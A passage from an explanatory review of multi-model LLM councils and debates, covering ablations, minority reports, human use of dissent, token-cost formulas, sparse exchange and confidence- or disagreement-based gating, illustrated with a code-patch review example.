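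If all the facts fit into one prompt, the obvious solution is to give them to a single model. A council makes more sense when they don't fit or when some are confidential. Each member should then list its facts at the start, because the final record can't include a fact that nobody has stated. In DCI's opening, members give their views and concerns but are not asked for facts.

### Removing parts of DCI

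Prakash also tested three reduced versions of DCI. The full version scored 8.24, compared with 8.61 without roles, 8.32 without typed moves, and 8.33 without the closing procedure. None of the differences is statistically significant.

The experiment doesn't show whether any part helps, though these figures suggest that the parts are unnecessary. The reduced versions ran on 25 tasks, while 8.24 is the full version's average on all 45. If the 25 included few routine decisions, the full version's average on them would be closer to 8.60, its average on non-routine tasks, and two of the reduced versions would score lower than it. A fourth test, without the shared workspace, did not take place.

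The version of DCI without the closing procedure still ended every time. Members talked for a fixed number of rounds, and a model then extracted the answer from the discussion. A council that only needs to finish can do the same, so the reason to use DCI's closing procedure would have to be the record it leaves.

### What a minority report is worth

DCI produced a minority report in 98% of sessions and the other methods never did, but only DCI's program has a step that writes one. The single model listed more objections than DCI on average (7.3 against 3.8) and more risks (10.5 against 4.3). DCI used about 62,500 tokens for each objection it listed, and the single model used about 520. Longer lists aren't necessarily better, but the single model also scored higher for identifying risks. Prakash did not ask a single model to write a minority report, which would have been the natural control.

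A session can produce a report without any member dissenting, so the 98% of sessions with a report may include some without dissent. The report from the sample session about processing events describes the rejected ledger as better for audits but impractical, and all four members might have agreed with that. The program compiles the report from the finalists and the moves. In the patch review, B should write its own report, or at least confirm the program's version, so that A and C's view of the dispute doesn't replace B's.

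A real minority is right often enough to be worth recording. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) had three models from different companies discuss 1,754 questions for two rounds. The models ended split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone model was right on 175 of these (25.5%). More dissent survived than among Shu's judges, perhaps because one model was prompted to resist conformity and all three had to explain any change of position.

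The lone member was wrong in three quarters of the splits, so dissent alone doesn't justify overruling the majority. Having a language model read the debates and decide when to overrule the majority lowered accuracy. He et al. did better with a small statistical model, which used signs such as whether the minority had kept its position throughout and whether it had brought new evidence. When this model overruled the majority, it was right 81.2% of the time. However, it needed past debates with known answers, and some of the signs were ratings by GPT-4o. A minority report could give a human reader the same information by stating when the member first objected and what evidence it added.

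### Whether reviewers use the record

A maintainer who receives only the verdict "merge, 74%" has to trust it or reread the whole patch. With the record, the maintainer knows which one call to check. Knowing where members disagreed also helps a reviewer decide which cases to examine. Before discussion, Shu's panel was right 65.3% of the time when it split four to three, and 85.5% of the time otherwise.

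This benefit depends on people reading the record and acting on it. Prakash did not test whether they do, and warns that readers may ignore the minority report. In several experiments, people have seen AI advisers disagree, which is similar but not the same.

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked people to predict a stranger's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether someone would want a second date. Participants answered, saw the predictions and reasons of one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again. The advisers were simple statistical models with explanations written by GPT-4o, and each was right 70% of the time.

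When one of three advisers dissented, participants followed the majority less often. On the income task, participants who started with the right answer kept it against a wrong majority 21% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 60% when one adviser dissented. Those who started with a wrong answer switched to a right majority's answer 90% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 46% when one adviser dissented. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. The cases with dissent may also have been harder, since the advisers disagreed about them. Even so, participants seem to have trusted the panel less in general when an adviser dissented, and the dissent did not help them tell when the majority was wrong. When five advisers split three to two, the advice no longer produced a significant gain in accuracy on any task.

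People may also ignore disagreement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with the help of a system that assessed both photos and specifications. Some participants saw the two separate assessments as well as the combined advice. Seeing them led participants to follow the advice more often when the assessments agreed, but made no difference when they disagreed. Ignoring disagreement did no harm here, because the researchers had made the advice right 75% of the time in both cases. But this also meant that the advice was no more likely to be right when the assessments agreed, and people still relied on agreement. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and explaining the conflict and what it means for the system's reliability.

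Neither experiment gave people an objection they could check. A participant who saw an adviser dissent about a stranger's income could not look up the answer, but a maintainer can run B's call to check the objection. A better test would give maintainers the same patches with and without the open objections and count the faulty patches they merge in each case.

Until someone runs that test, it would be unwise to rely on maintainers to read to the end of the record. The program could put the open objection above the decision and refuse to merge until the maintainer makes the call or writes down why it isn't necessary. A maintainer in a hurry could still write "not needed", but the record would show who dismissed B's objection.

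## Which cases to send to a council, and at what cost

A maintainer who handles hundreds of patches a month can't hold a session on each one. DCI used about 62 times as many tokens as a single model, and much simpler councils still use several times as many as a vote. To save tokens, the maintainer should first decide whether a case needs a council, which requires some idea of how many tokens a session uses and which cases benefit from one.

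### How the cost grows

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives formulas for the tokens in a debate. Suppose that n members each write one answer per round for t rounds. Let p be the length of the question with its instructions, and a the length of an answer. From the second round on, each member also reads the n − 1 answers that the others wrote in the previous round. The total is

tokens = n × t × (p + a) + (t − 1) × n × (n − 1) × a

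The last term is the cost of the models reading one another's output, and it grows roughly with n² × t. If the program resends the whole transcript every round, this term becomes n² × t × (t − 1) / 2 × a, so it also grows with the square of the number of rounds.

If the patch and instructions in the patch review total 600 tokens and each answer is 400 tokens long, getting one answer uses 1,000 tokens.

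| Council | Tokens if members read only the last round | Tokens if they reread everything |
|---|---|---|
| 3 members, 3 rounds | 13,800 | 19,800 |
| 5 members, 3 rounds | 31,000 | 45,000 |
| 10 members, 3 rounds | 102,000 | 150,000 |
| 5 members, 6 rounds | 70,000 | 180,000 |

Going from five members to ten more than triples the cost. Going from three rounds to six roughly doubles it if members read only the last round, and quadruples it if they reread everything. The maintainer could have bought 31 independent answers for the price of the cheaper council of five.

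A council can use more tokens than a single model and still cost less, because token prices differ between models. In *Reasoning Jury*, three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b used 7.6 times as many tokens per case as one call to Claude Opus 4.6. Checking 200 chains of reasoning cost $12.35 with the three copies, compared with $79.13 with Opus, and the copies were more accurate. Pooling the copies' findings without a discussion cost $6.50 and was two points less accurate. Discussion also takes longer, because each round has to wait for the one before it, whereas models that answer independently can run at the same time.

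### Reading only some of the peers

A council can use fewer tokens through *sparse exchange*, in which each member reads only some of the others. If each of the ten members in the table reads two others instead of nine, the total falls from 102,000 tokens to 46,000.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CortexDebate*, choose the peers anew in every round. For each pair of members, the program calculates how useful one should be to the other:

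weight = ability × confidence × difference / absence

It estimates ability from the size of the model and of its training data. Confidence is the average that the member has stated so far, difference measures how unlike the two members' texts have been, and absence counts the exchanges in which the member took no part. Each member then reads only the peers whose weight is at least average. (As printed, the formula divides by zero in the first round, when nobody can have missed anything, so the program must treat that round differently.)

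If A and C defend the patch in similar words and B objects, A would tend to read B and skip C, which saves tokens while still showing A the objection. But members can agree in different words, and the formula still rewards them for sounding sure.

Sun and colleagues report that their method shortened members' input by up to 70.79% and raised accuracy by up to 12.33 points over earlier methods. Both figures are best cases, and most of the tests had 100 questions. A discussion with sparse exchange takes less computation, but it isn't necessarily worthwhile. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment, conformity was already high when members read only two peers, and the debates were still no more accurate than revising alone.

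### What else the budget could buy

If a member has a fixed number of tokens per answer, reading its peers' text leaves fewer tokens for its own reasoning. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) concludes from this that a vote over independent answers is at least as accurate as a debate on the same budget, unless the peers' text raises the highest accuracy a member can reach. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

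The best result for councils comes from Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. They ran copies of Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, varied the settings of each method, and estimated computing time. The table gives the best setting of each method, up to about 20 times the computing time of one answer.

| Method | Best setting | Accuracy (%) |
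|---|---|---|
| One answer | – | 64.3 |
| Self-consistency | 10 answers | 68.7 |
| Debate | 4 members, 2 rounds | 70.0 |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 models, 4 layers | 71.4 |

Wunderlich and colleagues recommend self-consistency up to about three times the cost of one answer, and mixture-of-agents above that. In mixture-of-agents, each layer of models writes new answers from those of the previous layer. Spending about five times the cost of one answer was enough for most of the gain. Debate was more efficient than self-consistency when it had more members than rounds. Self-consistency stopped improving at around ten answers and debate at around four members, while mixture-of-agents kept improving up to five models and four layers.

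The leads of 1.3 and 2.7 points are small, since each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about three points. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that because every method answered the same questions. The best results for debate and mixture-of-agents were also chosen from more settings. Mixture-of-agents is hardly a discussion, because no model has to defend a claim or answer an objection.

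Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reexamined nine published studies, including the one by Wunderlich and colleagues. On average, systems of several communicating models scored 4.2 points lower than repeated sampling or a single model on a matched budget. Only Wunderlich's study favoured the communicating systems on average, by 2.0 points. These systems beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those leads disappeared against repeated sampling. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the collection probably leans towards negative results.

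Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new test with the small Llama 3.1 8B on 250 MMLU-Pro questions. Five copies that debated for three rounds scored 56.7% with 19,571 tokens per question, and a vote over 16 answers scored 58.1% with 13,982. That difference could easily be due to chance. Mixture-of-agents, however, scored 7.2 points below a vote that used the same number of tokens (95% interval 2.8 to 11.8), so its success with the larger Llama doesn't seem to generalize.

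Money may be better spent on a stronger model than on either method. In experiments by Wunderlich and colleagues, no arrangement of the 8-billion-parameter Llama reached 53%, even when it cost more than a single answer from the 70-billion-parameter version, which scored 64.3%.

If a council does hold a discussion, two rounds are usually enough. Ferreira and colleagues found that mixed teams scored 84.6% after one round and 87.2% after two, with no further gain up to five. The debates in Wunderlich's study also did best with two rounds.

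### Opening a discussion only when answers are uncertain

Extra computing helps most on hard questions. Averaged over all methods, Wunderlich and colleagues found that using 15 to 20 times as much computing raised accuracy by 9.0 points on hard questions and 2.2 points on easy ones. *Gating* is meant to exploit this difference. The program collects one or more answers that take little computing, measures their confidence or agreement, and opens a discussion only if that measure is low.

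A, B and C use 3,000 tokens in total to answer once each about the patch. If their answers differ, those answers serve as the first round of a three-round session, and the rest of the session uses another 10,800 tokens. If a quarter of patches need a session, the average is 5,700 tokens per patch, compared with 13,800 if every patch gets one.

Eo, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Debate Only When Necessary*, use a single answer to decide whether to hold a debate. The program averages the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer, or asks the model to state its confidence if those probabilities aren't available. If the confidence is above a threshold, the answer stands. Otherwise two more members answer, and each of the three reads the others' answers and confidence, revises its own answer once and votes. The table averages the results of five models on MuSR and StrategyQA.

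| Method | MuSR: accuracy (%) | MuSR: calls | StrategyQA: accuracy (%) | StrategyQA: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 52.8 | 1 | 75.1 | 1 |
| Vote over nine answers | 53.1 | 9 | 74.8 | 9 |
| Debate on every question | 53.3 | 6 | 76.0 | 6 |
| Debate when confidence is low | 54.7 | 1.4 | 76.1 | 2.3 |

Gating, or debating only selected questions, saves a lot compared with debating every question, but the gain in accuracy is doubtful. With Llama 3.3 70B on MuSR, the number of calls implies that the program debated only about three of the 756 questions, yet it got 11 more right than the single model, so most of that gain can't have come from discussion. With Llama 3.1 8B on StrategyQA, gating got one more question right than always debating or never debating. The vote among nine answers from one model was also a weak baseline, because Eo and colleagues set the models' randomness to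 zero, which should make those answers nearly identical.

A 2026 successor, *From Argument Components to Graphs* (Baba and Chudziak), gives better evidence that selection matters. In it, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether one statement in a student essay supports another, attacks it or does neither. If its confidence was 70% or less, two advocates argued for the two most likely labels and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro decided. Debating only these pairs, 14% of the 2,407, gave an average F1 score of 0.585 over the three labels, compared with 0.562 without debate and 0.561 with debate on every pair. These debates corrected 84 labels and made 48 correct ones wrong, while debating every pair corrected 249 and made 236 wrong.

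Gemini 2.5 Pro alone scored 0.578, and Baba and Chudziak did not test whether the gated system's small lead could be due to chance. They also chose the threshold on the test data. They did not run a control that sent the same 14% to Gemini 2.5 Pro without a debate, which might have worked as well.

A vote can settle a disagreement between models without any discussion. In *LLMs as a Jury*, two models answered first, and two more answered only if the first two disagreed. They disagreed on 3% of school maths problems and 60% to 70% of the hardest questions. A vote then decided the answer, and this was as accurate as asking all four models every time.

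### Safe to discuss, but not more useful

In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) asked how well a few low-compute answers can predict which questions need a debate. They compared one answer, a vote of three, and a debate between two members with a moderator. They tested two small models on 300 MuSiQue questions, which require combining facts from several passages, and 150 school maths problems.

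Each method could generate at most 960 tokens per question, but actual use differed. On MuSiQue, Llama's debates typically generated 518 tokens and its votes 26. A debate also required reading the passages seven times, compared with three for a vote.

| Test and model (accuracy, %) | One answer | Vote of three | Debate | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 | 57.7 |
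| MuSiQue, Ministral 3 8B | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.0 | 62.7 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3 | 83.3 | 60.7 | 90.7 |
| GSM8K, Ministral 3 8B | 90.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 | 95.3 |

The perfect selector always picks a method that got the question right, if there is one. On MuSiQue it beats the best single method by about 14 points with both models. Part of that gap is luck, because any three noisy attempts will sometimes include a right answer that nobody could have predicted.

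Hu and colleagues then tried a simple gate on MuSiQue that starts a debate only if all three sampled answers differ. It scored 45.0% with Llama and 50.7% with Ministral, 1.3 and 1.7 points above the best single method. Both gains could be due to chance, and they are only 11% and 19% of the gain from a perfect choice between voting and debating. The gate costs about half as much as debating every question.

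The next table shows why debate gains so little by comparing it with the vote at each level of agreement. The totals are calculated from the published accuracies.

| First three answers | Llama: wrong verdicts repaired | Llama: right verdicts lost | Ministral: wrong verdicts repaired | Ministral: right verdicts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 17 of 61 | 18 of 66 | 5 of 26 | 8 of 72 |
| Two agree | 14 of 56 | 17 of 43 | 8 of 52 | 16 of 57 |
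| All differ | 16 of 62 | 2 of 12 | 14 of 75 | 9 of 18 |

Debate corrected about a quarter of Llama's wrong verdicts and 15% to 19% of Ministral's, whether or not the first answers agreed. Disagreement therefore doesn't predict which errors a debate can correct. But when the first answers disagree, the vote is usually wrong, so a debate has few right verdicts to overturn. When all three of Ministral's answers differed, debate overturned half of the right verdicts, but there were only 18.

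### When everyone agrees on a wrong answer

Gating on disagreement has a blind spot. If A, B and C all overlook the empty list, they agree, and nobody ever discusses the patch. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, 31 of Llama's 47 useful debates were on questions where at least two of the three answers agreed, so the gate would have skipped them. (The abstract describes all 31 as unanimous, but only 17 were.)

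Suppose a council discusses only the patches on which the first answers disagree. If the first answers agree on 800 of 1,000 patches and are wrong on 10% of these, and half of the verdicts on the other 200 are wrong, there are 180 errors in total. Discussion could correct at most the 100 errors on disputed patches, so 80 would remain. Since models share many of their errors, the first answers should at least come from different models.

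Sending the unanimous cases to a debate as well doesn't help, because Llama's debates on them corrected 17 verdicts but made 18 correct ones wrong. Asking the model to look for errors in its answers didn't help either. Hu and colleagues asked Llama to give one reason why each of its 127 unanimous answers might be wrong and to decide whether to change it. It changed all 127, including the 66 that were right, perhaps only because of how they worded the request.

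Agreement after a discussion is an even less reliable sign that an answer is right. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test, the five members were unanimously wrong on 16.4% of questions after debating, compared with 2.4% when they answered independently. This is a problem for councils that use agreement to decide after each round whether to continue. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026), a judge scores the agreement after every round, and the debate stops once the accumulated scores are decisive. On school maths, this cut the number of calls from 15 to about 4, while accuracy fell from 99.0% to 97.0%. Morandi warns that the method saves calls safely only where the judge's score correlates with correctness.

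The blind spot calls for a check that doesn't depend on the members' opinions. The maintainer could test a random 50 of the 800 agreed patches. If five fail, about 10% of the rest are probably faulty too, and the gate is missing too many of them. For a patch to important code, running the call with an empty list makes sense even if all the members approve, because it costs less than one answer from any of them.
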